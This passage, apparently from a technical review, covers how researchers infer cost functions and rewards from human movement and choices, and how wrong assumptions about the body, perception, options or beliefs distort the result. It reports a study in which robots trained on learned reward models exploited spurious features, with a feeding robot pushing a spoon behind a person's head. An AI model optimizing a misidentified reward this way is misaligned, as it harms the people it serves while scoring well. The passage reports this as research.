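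These were toy problems with two or three numbers and no human data. The test assumes convex costs and constraints, so the team says it will need to be extended for more complex mechanical systems. When a list fails, the test also doesn't show what to add, and the team leaves finding new costs to future work.

A list can produce a small distance even when its candidates are wrong. For the person at the window, the distance is zero even though neither candidate has anything to do with why they are standing there. Adding candidates can also shrink the distance. For example, targets at −1,000 and 1,000 can explain any position between them. An extra candidate never increases the distance, because the method can give it zero weight, so choosing the list with the smallest distance favors long lists. But the simulated walker showed that extra candidates can ruin the weights. The test is good for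 rejecting lists that lack needed candidates, but researchers need another way to recognize lists that have too many.

### A different list for the same reaches

The recordings from the bar experiment show how reanalyzing the same movements can change their explanation. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) used data from 15 participants. It dropped three of the eight original candidate costs (hand jerk, angle jerk and effort), added hand and joint velocities, and let the weights change during the movement.

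Joint acceleration dominated the inferred cost, mainly near the start and end of each reach. Torque change contributed somewhat in the middle, and energy had little influence. In Berret and colleagues' mixture, energy had contributed about as much as joint smoothness, which included joint acceleration. Smooth joint motion was therefore important in both analyses, but energy only in the earlier one. The change in the list of candidate costs doesn't necessarily explain this difference, because Mehrdad and colleagues also changed the fitting method, the scaling of the weights and the data they fitted, which now included joint velocities.

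They also suggest that the disagreement arose because the fixed-weight model fitted so badly that many mixtures would have done equally poorly. In their comparison, it missed the recorded joint angles by 15.4° on average, while their own weights, fitted separately for each person and posture, missed by 9.6°. If they are right, it may be impossible to tell from the bar data whether people were saving energy.

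Their own result is open to a similar objection. They allowed a new set of seven weights for every two samples of the recording, so a reach with 100 samples has 350 weights. They also fitted one time-varying cost to everyone and report that it reduced the error by about 27%. But the errors they list for the five postures average 12.5°, against 15.7° for the fixed weights, a reduction of 20%. The 27% comes from an overall figure identical to one they give for a single posture in a different analysis, so it may be a copying mistake.

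Dahmani and colleagues included distance from the bar in their list of candidate costs and kept the weights fixed during each reach. They reported errors of about 4° for one participant. A missing candidate cost could explain some of the error that Mehrdad and colleagues attribute to fixed weights, but one participant is too little evidence to be sure.

### When a robot's list lacks what a person wants

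Early inverse reinforcement learning also depended on hand-chosen lists. Abbeel and Ng's driving program could assign value only to features that they had defined. Researchers who predict human reaching for robots also used weighted sums of hand-chosen features, partly for convenience. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, explain that using a weighted sum of "user defined features" makes learning the weights tractable. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, still chose an explicit list over a neural network because people can interpret the resulting cost and standard control software can use it, though they accept that a list can represent fewer costs.

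A robot with an incomplete list may misinterpret people's corrections. Suppose a person keeps twisting a robot's hand to hold a mug upright, but the robot only has a feature for distance from the table. Each twist also moves the mug up or down a little, so the robot changes how much weight it gives to that distance. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help if the robot assumes that one of the rewards on its list is correct. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to conclude that no reward on its list is correct.

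They used the standard model of noisy optimality, in which the probability of a movement x is proportional to

e^(−βC(x))

β measures how reliably the person chooses low-cost movements. If two movements cost 1 and 3, a person with β = 2 prefers the lower-cost one by about 55 to 1, while a person with β = 0 picks at random. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues made the robot infer it together with the weights, after fixing the overall size of the weights so that rescaling them couldn't have the same effect as changing β. The inferred β is high for any set of weights under which the person's behavior makes sense. If the behavior looks random under every set, β is low for all of them, and the robot can ignore the input or ask what the person meant.

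To test this, the team asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right feature for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which wasn't on the list, the robot correctly had low confidence in every reward.

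The method worked less well when people started from a different position. They were still avoiding their body, but some of their paths also kept well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. The distance test has the same weakness, because it misses an unlisted cost whenever something on the list can explain the same movement. Low confidence can also falsely suggest that a cost is missing from the list. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the mathematically best path drops it to the table at once. The robot was unsure after a single demonstration, though all 12 together indicated the right feature.

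The robot has to respond quickly to corrections, so Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut. The robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A hard sideways push that lowers the cup slightly is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wasn't trying to do that. Another 12 people used this system in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, it ended up significantly closer to the desired behavior than a robot with a fixed β, and in the other two there was no significant difference. The robot avoided learning something false, but it still had no way to learn that the mug should be upright.

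### What neural reward models use instead of a list

A neural network can learn its own features, so the designer doesn't have to list them. Developers often train such reward models on pairs of behaviors, using the assumption that people prefer B to A with probability

e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

where r is the reward the network assigns. The designer still chooses the network's inputs, its architecture and the pairs to compare, and any of these can affect what it learns.

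In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks for three simulated robot tasks. They generated more than 52,000 comparisons per task from a true reward they had written, so they used no human judgments. They then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward and another to maximize the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
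|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it toward the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The network should have learned to reward a short distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it learned to reward a signed difference in position, which keeps improving after the spoon passes the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

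Tien and colleagues also varied how many irrelevant inputs the network received. In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and on control effort, but the network could also see the joint angles and their speeds. Removing these inputs improved performance greatly, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Distractors had a similar effect on the walker, but the consequences here were worse. The walker with wrong weights took nearly the right step because it faced the same task under the same constraints, whereas the robots searched for the highest reward and ended up in situations that the comparisons hadn't covered.

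Language models' reward models have a further source of bias because they usually start from a base model, a network already trained on a large body of text, which developers then adjust using people's comparisons of answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored single-word answers to 54 variations of questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

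The comparisons used for training don't explain this difference. One developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, but the Gemma version ranked forms of "Love" highest while the Llama version ranked forms of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the base models' word probabilities. When they trained new reward models with identical data and settings, the difference persisted across different sources and amounts of data. Single-word answers are a narrow measure of values, and the result doesn't show which model is closer to what people want. But either at least one of the two misrepresents the preferences behind the shared data, or those data don't settle which value ranks higher and the ranking came from the base model.

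If the list of candidate costs is short and explicit, a critic can see that it omits fairness or distance from a person's body. A neural model may represent both, but nobody can find its biases by reading a list of weights. Finding them requires experiments like these.

### Shorter lists, omitted candidates and learned features

One remedy for a list that is too long is to favor sparse weights, meaning weights that are mostly zero. Rebula and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the fitting error, so that the method minimizes

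error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

where a larger λ pushes more weights to zero. The scaling has to suit the penalty. If the weights are positive and always add up to one, the penalty is the same for every mixture and has no effect. Rebula and colleagues fixed the sum of the squared weights instead, which avoids this problem.

A sparsity penalty makes the weights easier to interpret and may remove distractors that contribute little. However, it favors simple explanations, and people may care about many things at once. It also can't reliably select the right one of two close substitutes, such as squared and cubed torque. It will tend to keep only one of them, and the weights won't show that the other would have done almost as well.

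Leaving out one candidate at a time is more informative. Rebula and colleagues propose fitting the weights under several conditions, removing each candidate in turn, and checking whether the remaining weights become less consistent across conditions. If they become much less consistent, the removed candidate is probably needed to explain the movement. Rebula and colleagues did not test this method. If two candidates are nearly interchangeable, both look unnecessary, because removing either one changes little while the other remains. Removing them together would show that at least one is needed. The method also assumes that a person's true weights stay the same across conditions, and it can't detect a cost that was never on the list.

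Of these remedies, only learned features can find something the researcher didn't think of. They also make a wrong model harder to detect, because a flexible model can explain almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues see much more human input as the only solution, since each example may fit some reward but eventually no single reward will fit them all. The examples also have to be varied. Tien and colleagues likewise recommend collecting broader data and actively asking people for the comparisons a model needs. For the feeding robot, that would mean asking people to compare a spoon at the mouth with a spoon behind the head, which the original examples rarely or never included.

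## Errors about the body, the task or the mind that look like preferences

Even a researcher with the right candidate cost functions has to make other assumptions, such as the mass of the arm, the limits on its movement, what the person can see and how they plan. If one of these assumptions is false, the fitting procedure can compensate only by changing the weights, so a mistake about the person's body or situation leads to a mistaken conclusion about what they want.

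### How a wrong mass becomes impatience

A person moves a mass m over a distance d in a time T. The acceleration they need grows with d/T², so the force grows with m·d/T². Squaring the force and adding it up over the movement gives an effort cost proportional to m²d²/T³. If the person also dislikes spending time, at a rate of λ per second, the total is

C(T) = c·m²d²/T³ + λT

where c is a known constant. A fast reach costs more effort and a slow one costs more time. The total is lowest where its slope in T is zero, which gives

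λ = 3c·m²d²/T⁴

An analyst who knows the mass and the distance can time a single reach and calculate λ, the person's impatience. But if the analyst overestimates the mass by 10%, m² is 21% too large, and so is the inferred λ. The person seems more impatient than they are because the analyst thinks they are moving a heavier arm at that speed.

More reaches of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, even at distances the analyst didn't use to fit the model. Solving for the time gives T = (3c·m²d²/λ)^(1/4), where mass and impatience appear only in the ratio m²/λ. The analyst's values for m² and λ are both 21% too high, so the errors cancel and the predicted times are correct at every distance.

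Now the person picks up a load equal to the arm's true mass, m. The total mass doubles, and since T grows with the square root of the mass, a reach that took 0.5 seconds takes 0.707 seconds. The analyst thinks the mass has gone from 1.1m to 2.1m and predicts 0.691 seconds, about 2% too short. The error shows up only when the dynamics change. Even then, a 21% error in the person's estimated impatience leaves a gap of only 16 milliseconds between the predicted and actual times, which ordinary variation between reaches could easily hide.

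If the analyst infers λ again from the loaded reaches, the assumed mass is only 5% too high, so the new λ is about 10% too high instead of 21%. The person appears 9% less impatient when carrying a load, although their true λ never changed. This matters for studies in which the inferred costs shift with the conditions, as they did when Vu and colleagues changed the speed and load of pointing movements. In *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control*, 15 people reached from nine arm postures to nine areas on a board. The best mixture of motion costs and force costs depended on the starting and final postures, which affect the load on the muscles. The researchers conclude that the nervous system adjusts how much it relies on different controllers. That may be right, but a constant error in the body model can also make the inferred weights shift with the load. One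 way to check is to repeat the inference with several plausible masses and see whether the shift remains.

Comparisons between people have the same weakness. If the analyst assumes that everyone's arm has the same mass, a person whose arm is 10% heavier than assumed will reach about 5% more slowly and seem 17% less impatient.

### The bar experiment with muscles

Berret and colleagues modeled the arm as if a motor at each joint could produce any torque at any moment. Real muscles can only pull, they work in opposing groups, and their force takes time to build up. A model without that delay may need a penalty on jerk to keep the torques from changing abruptly. If so, some of the smoothness that people seem to want would be a property of muscle.

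*Optimality Principles in Human Point-to-Manifold Reaching Accounting for Muscle Dynamics* (Wochner, Driess and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the mixture of energy and smoothness still explains human reaching when the model includes muscles. The simulated arm had two joints and six muscles. Each muscle's force depended on its length, contraction speed and activation level, which lagged behind the command. Each reach used six constant commands, one per muscle, to bring the arm to rest in a new position. The score was the squared distance by which the hand missed the bar plus a small multiple of the cost under test. No formula gives the resulting movement directly, so the computer tried 10 random sets of commands, then ran 600 more rounds, using earlier results to choose the commands for each.

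The team compared seven single costs with two combinations: energy plus angle jerk, and the same two plus effort, the sum of the squared muscle commands. They thought a model with muscles might need the effort term, because effort is the only one of these costs that depends directly on the muscle commands. They report that a combination of costs best predicts how people reach for the bar. Both combinations include energy and angle jerk, so the main costs in the earlier result still hold with the new body model.

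| | Torque-driven arm | Muscle-driven arm |
|---|---|---|
| What moves the joints | One torque at each joint | Six muscles |
| Starting postures | Five | One |
| Weights | Inferred for each person | Fixed in advance |
| Costs in the best model | Energy and joint smoothness | A combination that includes energy and angle jerk |

This is reassuring about which costs belong in the mixture, but not about their weights. Wochner and colleagues chose the weights beforehand and solved only the forward problem, so their study can't show whether adding muscles would change the weights inferred from a person's movements. The constant commands are also a simplification that limits which movements the simulated arm can make.

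### Smooth movement without a taste for smoothness

Harris and Wolpert (1998), in *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning*, explained smooth movement using only the goal of ending accurately when larger motor commands are noisier, with no penalty for roughness.

A small calculation shows why this favors smooth movement. Suppose a movement needs a total push of 10 units, and the random error in each push has a standard deviation of 10% of its size. A single push of 10 has an error variance of 1. Two pushes of 5 have a variance of 0.25 each, or 0.5 together, so spreading out the push halves the variance. In general, for pushes u₁, u₂ and so on, and noise in proportion k,

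variance = k²(u₁² + u₂² + …)

When motor noise grows with the size of the command, a penalty on inaccuracy also penalizes large commands, in the same form as an effort cost. An analyst who leaves out the noise will see someone avoiding large commands and infer that they dislike effort, when they only want to be accurate. Someone with twice the noise would seem to dislike effort four times as much, even if they cared about accuracy equally.

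The theory predicts the paths of arm movements and saccades (the rapid jumps of the eyes), the loss of accuracy at higher speeds, and the way people slow down on tight curves when drawing. According to *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, the best plan without this kind of noise is to push as hard as possible one way and then the other, but people don't move like that.

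Other researchers dispute the physiology. *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* argues that most of the variability in muscle force comes from how the nervous system controls movement, and that Harris and Wolpert relied on a "non-physiological assumption". *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling reveals that motor planning variability contributes to the speed-accuracy tradeoff* combines a detailed muscle model with recordings from the motor cortex of reaching monkeys. It attributes part of the speed-accuracy trade-off to variation in the plan, without ruling out noise in carrying it out. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review, still describes signal-dependent noise as the basis of a unifying cost for eye and arm movements.

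These objections concern the source and size of the noise, but they don't change the mathematical point that an accuracy goal combined with noise can look like a dislike of effort. The difference between the two explanations would matter to an engineer whose robot takes over the movement with motors much less variable than muscles. If the person only wants accuracy, the robot could move abruptly, but if they dislike jerky motion, it should still move smoothly.

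### Uncertain sight that looks like reluctance

Perception can mislead an analyst in a similar way. A person reaches for targets that appear at random to the left or right of center, with a variance of 4 square centimeters. They see each target's position with an error variance of 1 square centimeter. Because they know that targets cluster around the center, their best guess is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, times the position they see. For a target 2 cm to the right, they will land 1.6 cm to the right on average.

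An analyst who assumes perfect sight might explain the shortfall with a cost on moving away from the center:

C(x) = (x − 2)² + wx²

This is lowest at x = 2/(1 + w), which equals 1.6 when w = 0.25. If dim light raises the error variance to 4, the person moves only half the distance on average, and w rises to 1. Only the lighting has changed, but the person now seems four times as reluctant to move.

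The scatter of the reaches helps separate the two explanations. Someone who sees perfectly but dislikes moving would land at 1.6 cm every time, while someone with uncertain sight would average 1.6 cm with a standard deviation of 0.8 cm, because what they see varies between attempts. Muscle noise also scatters the reaches, so the analyst has to model both sources of scatter or measure eyesight separately. Fitting only a person's average path, as Berret and colleagues did, discards this information.

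Some researchers therefore build noise into the inference. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System II*, a project listing from HKHLR, a high-performance computing network in the German state of Hesse, defines the problem as inferring an agent's cost function together with other properties. Inverse rational control similarly infers an agent's beliefs along with its reward. In each case, the answer depends on the assumed form of the noise or the beliefs, and that assumption can also be wrong.

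### A constraint the analyst doesn't know about

In the earlier example of a person who wants to stand at 10 but meets a wall at 7, the slope of their cost at 7 is 2(7 − 10) = −6. The wall's multiplier in the KKT conditions is +6, which balances that slope. An analyst who doesn't know about the wall has to explain the 6 with another cost. A pull toward 0 has a slope of 14 at that point, so a weight of about 0.43 balances the equation. The fit leaves no residual, even though the analyst has mistaken the wall for a preference. In movement studies, a stiff joint or an instruction to keep the shoulder still can be mistaken for a preference in the same way.

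AI researchers have studied a version of this mistake in which the observer is wrong about the person's options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

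The standard model of noisy choice gives the size of this error. If a shopper's favorite packet is worth 2 to them and the other is worth 0, they choose their favorite with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on whether the shopper prefers the flashy packet or the cheap one. After seeing the shopper buy the flashy packet once, it will put the odds that they prefer it at about 7 to 1. If the robot took into account that the shopper had noticed only the flashy packet, the odds would stay even.

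Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A simulated person demonstrated the best route to a goal among those available to them, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and each extra step. The researchers then compared what the robot did with what it would have done if it had known the person's real options. They call the difference regret, and a negative value means the mistake happened to help.

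| Options the robot assumed | Who had the best route | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the person had | Both | 0.04 |
| More than the person had | Both | −0.04 |
| Some extra and some missing | Both | −0.001 |
| More than the person had | Only the robot's list | 0.228 |
| Some extra and some missing | Only the robot's list | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes were harmless. A few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7, produced the large average in the last row. Such cases can occur when the person's chosen route is the worst one on the robot's list. The person chose it because their other options were even worse, but the robot assumes they rejected shorter routes with less lava, so it infers that they prefer longer routes and more lava.

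The first two rows are exact opposites because, if a person would choose the same route from either of two lists, swapping their list with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

They suggest that a robot should err toward assuming too many options, because this makes the worst case less likely. But this doesn't always help. The peanut robot assumed too many options, including a better one that the shopper never considered, which puts it in the fourth row. The researchers also drew most of the lists at random. In one test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

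### When the person is wrong about the world

An analyst can measure everything correctly and still misjudge a person's preferences if that person's beliefs are false. Someone lifts a carton they think is full, but it is half empty, so the total mass they are moving is half what they expect. If they keep to the duration they planned, T, the reach takes √2 times as long as they would have chosen had they known the true mass. The inferred impatience depends on 1/T⁴, so an analyst who uses the true mass will infer a quarter of the real value. Measuring the carton better won't help, because the person planned for the mass they expected.

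Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine addressed this problem in 2018 by inferring a person's beliefs about the dynamics. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites their work as showing that learning these beliefs explicitly makes the inferred reward more accurate. In later work that the paper also summarizes, one group tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Another group found that an observer who knows which kind of irrationality a person has can sometimes infer the reward better from that person than from a perfectly rational expert.

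### Which behavioral models tolerate mistakes

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which mistakes each standard behavioral model is robust to. A person acts according to one rule, while an observer assumes another and looks for a reward that would explain the behavior under the assumed rule. The observer's model is robust to this mistake if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent under the paper's weaker standard if they have the same best policies, and under its stricter standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

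They compare exact optimality with two forms of noisy optimality. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's long-term value. A causal-entropy agent, the kind that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied, receives a bonus for random choices.

| Assumed model | Mistakes that preserve the best policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
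|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong amount of noise |
| Causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The middle row shows that a person's errors don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action in each situation is still the one they choose most often. Random slips meet this condition, but many systematic biases don't, and these are the kind of error that worried Christiano. For example, a person who overvalues immediate rewards may choose the second-best action almost every time, and the observer will then mistake it for the best one.

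All three models fail both standards if the observer is wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor. More generally, any behavioral model whose predictions stay the same when shaping terms are added to the reward fails if the discount factor is wrong, and any model whose predictions stay the same when reward is shifted among next states fails if the dynamics are wrong.

These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, complete knowledge of the person's policy, and no restriction on what the reward might be. They also require exact equivalence. Skalse and Abate later showed that nearly correct dynamics or a nearly correct discount factor can't guarantee a reward with similar best policies, although they had presumed in their previous paper, from 2023, that the policies would be similar.

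### Why a tiny mistake can mislead badly

Researchers need a measure of distance between rewards to say how wrong a reward is. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) remove the shaping terms and shifts of reward among next states that don't affect how a reward ranks policies, then scale both rewards to the same size and compare them. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means the rankings are exact opposites. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward instead of the other does only limited harm.

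By their theorem, any error in the discount factor, however small, removes every guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The theorem applies to any behavioral model that is unaffected by shaping terms, in any environment where actions make a difference.

The earlier shaping example shows why. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 9 on entering a room canceled a loss of 10 on leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.91, the same loss counts for 9.1, so a detour through the room is worse by 0.1. If both added terms are ten thousand times larger, the detour is worse by 1,000. Two agents who discount at 0.9, one with these extra terms in its reward and one without, behave identically. An observer who assumes 0.91 must therefore infer the same reward for both, and that reward will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

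Mistakes about the dynamics have the same effect. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to step right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward could give 1 for each move, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behavior on the slippery grid. On a grid where every step goes as intended, the first reward favors moving right and the second penalizes it. Their theorem covers any mistake about the dynamics, even one that affects a single action in a single state.

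A third theorem concerns errors in the observed behavior and applies to every behavioral model in which small changes to the reward produce small changes in behavior, including both forms of noisy optimality. Under the standard noisy model, someone who prefers one of two options by a reward of 0.02 chooses it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference, which puts the distance at its maximum of 1.

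Ruling out such weak preferences doesn't avoid this if the observer still allows every reward of some fixed size, because nearly all of a reward's size can come from shaping terms that don't affect behavior.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a negative theorem. They studied an observer who chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under an assumed behavioral model. They proved that when actions vary continuously, there is always a possible person whose behavior almost exactly matches the model's predictions but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

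In their deliberately perverse example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the data consist of a single action. The hypothetical person follows the assumed model exactly unless their reward has an extreme value. In that case, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval is so narrow that the person's overall behavior hardly changes, but it contains the only action the observer has seen. In practice, this would require a person's biases to match the particular recordings the observer happened to collect.

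Hong and colleagues then proved that under two assumptions, a more accurate model of the person does limit the error in the reward. They assume that the data determine a unique reward, and that the log-probability of each action curves downward by at least a fixed amount c as the reward parameters change. This condition, strong log-concavity, means roughly that once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The result is

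average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence between the person's real behavior and the assumed model, averaged over the situations the person encounters. It is zero when the two match. Since the bound applies to the squared error, halving the guaranteed error requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

With a divergence of 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.1 when c = 2, but lowering c to 0.02 raises that limit to 1, which is useless if the parameter can only range from 0 to 1. A small c means that behavior barely depends on the reward, which is the practical non-uniqueness that movement researchers also face.

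The team also derived limits on D for particular mistakes. If a person's beliefs about the dynamics are off by Δ, then

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 1,000Δ. An error of 0.01 in the person's beliefs therefore allows a divergence of up to 10, which is too large for a useful guarantee. The divergence provably shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but experiments are needed to measure how large the error usually is.

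In one set of experiments, simulated people moved around a grid with lava, a modest reward at a waypoint and a larger reward at a more distant goal. Their moves went astray 30% of the time. Some underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily. An observer who assumed their beliefs were accurate would tend to conclude that they valued the goal more than they did. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew steadily as the observer's assumptions about the person became less accurate. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the observer had to infer where the player was trying to land.

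Hong and colleagues then collected landings from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of near-perfect play and gradually mixed in the imitated human behavior. Inferences about the intended landing site became more accurate as the model became more human. This is encouraging, but these models moved straight from near-perfect play toward human behavior, whereas a researcher improving a model in practice might correct one bias while introducing another.

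### Why the theorems and the simulations don't conflict

Skalse and Abate's theorems are about whether the inference is guaranteed to succeed. A single pair of rewards that produce the same behavior but rank policies differently rules out a guarantee, even if the inference works for almost every other reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and note that if the true reward comes from a known distribution, it may be more useful to ask how often the inference succeeds.

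The simulations also left much less room for error. In each one, the observer had to infer a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing site, and could not explain behavior with extra terms for entering and leaving a room. Impatience was likewise the only unknown in the analysis of reaching movements, which limited the effect of a 10% error in mass to a 21% change in the inferred impatience. The cost for Rebula and colleagues' simulated walker had three weights, and assuming a leg mass or walking speed 10% too high caused moderate errors in the inferred weights. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward is still among them. A short list of candidates therefore limits the damage from a wrong body model but increases the risk of leaving out what the person cares about.

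The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers that define two rewards. A preference of 0.02 for an option and a preference of 0.02 against it are almost the same by that measure, but as far apart as two rewards can be by Skalse and Abate's. The appropriate measure depends on how a machine uses the reward it has inferred. If it acts only on strong preferences, confusing two weak ones does little harm. If it optimizes whatever reward it has inferred, getting the sign wrong leads it to choose the wrong option, however weak the preference.

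Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues' measure for this reason, and call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that nobody has shown to be plausible. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. They also warn that someone who relies on their bound when the condition is false could unknowingly infer a disastrously wrong reward.

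## Whether inferred objectives predict new people, tasks and conditions

Researchers can test an inferred cost function without settling these theoretical disputes, by using it to predict behavior that wasn't used to infer it. A correct prediction is stronger evidence for the cost function the more the new behavior differs from the old. Someone's eleventh reach, for example, can be predicted well without a cost function, by assuming it will resemble their previous ten.

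### Five tests, roughly in order of difficulty

| What the cost has to predict | What success argues against | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same trials | Weights that don't even reproduce the recordings | The weights may fit accidents of those trials |
| New trials by the same person | A fit to noise | A stored habit would also pass |
| New people in the same task | A fit to one person's quirks | People with similar bodies may move alike for other reasons |
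| New tasks | A memorized path, or a candidate cost that stands in for an unlisted one | Errors in the body model may cancel |
| Changed dynamics | A cost with the old dynamics built into it | Some rival costs may agree under both sets of dynamics |

The last two tests matter most to anyone who thinks the person really optimizes the inferred cost function. In the earlier examples, the observer who misread the person at the window made no wrong predictions until a target moved, and the analyst who assumed the wrong arm mass predicted reaching times correctly at every distance until the person picked up a load. Changing the dynamics also separates cost functions that are exactly equivalent in the original setting.

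Failure is hardest to explain away in the first two tests. If a cost can't predict new trials by the same person in the same task, either the model is poor or the person is inconsistent. Failure to predict a different person may mean only that the two people want different things. The order of the tests is approximate, because a new person reaching from a comfortable posture may be easier to predict than the original person reaching from an awkward one.

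### Recomputing the movement

The easiest test is to solve the forward problem with the inferred weights and compare the resulting movement with the recording. The bilevel method does this at every step of its search, but the residual method doesn't require it. In the earlier example, when the person stood at 12, beyond both targets, the residual method's only indication of a poor fit was a remaining slope of 4. Solving the forward problem with its weights gives a predicted position of 10, which makes the error of 2 obvious.

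Bečanović and colleagues (2024) cite 14 papers that use or advocate the residual method and remark that researchers using it rarely take this step, naming one exception. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the broader complaint that many studies of human movement report no quantitative comparison between prediction and recording, or use a measure tailored to the study. They also believe that theirs was the first study to test an inferred cost function on a person whose movements hadn't contributed to it.

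These are the impressions of researchers introducing their own methods, and neither group counted studies systematically. They still give good reason to think such tests are uncommon, particularly on new people.

### Two men walking after a stroke

*Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a cost inferred from one person's leg would work for another's. Several muscles cross each joint, so many combinations of muscle forces produce the same torque. The researchers assumed that at each instant the nervous system uses the combination with the lowest cost, within each muscle's limits, and looked for that cost among mixtures of 15 candidates from the biomechanics literature.

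The data came from two men, aged 79 and 62, whose strokes had affected their right sides. The older man had recovered more function, and the younger had severe spasticity, in which muscles tighten involuntarily, especially when stretched quickly. Both walked on a treadmill at about half a meter per second. Nobody can measure all the muscle forces in a living leg, so the "observed" forces were estimates from a model driven by the muscles' electrical activity. The model covered 35 muscles in one man and 34 in the other.

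The researchers used the bilevel method to infer a separate cost function for each of the four legs, then applied each function to the other man's corresponding leg. In the table, activation is how hard a muscle is working relative to its limits, and power is its force times the speed at which it changes length. Errors are in newtons.

| Leg | Largest weights | Error with its own cost | Error with the other man's cost | Error with the best single candidate |
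|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older man, unaffected | Peak activation 0.94 | 178 | 184 | 187 |
| Younger man, unaffected | Average activation (root mean square) 0.47, power 0.27 | 205 | 216 | 208 |
| Older man, affected | Power 0.56, average activation (root mean square) 0.34 | 213 | 283 | 236 |
| Younger man, affected | Power 0.90 | 165 | 257 | 181 |

The errors of 165 to 213 N for each leg's own cost appear to be errors on the training data, although Bečanović and colleagues describe them as errors on held-out data. The fitting used 1,010 time points per leg, which is all 10 recorded gait cycles at 101 points each. A mixture that can imitate any single candidate should fit its training data at least as well as every candidate does, so ranking first in all four legs is not evidence that it would predict the next step. Fitting the weights to five cycles and predicting the other five would have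 been an easy check.

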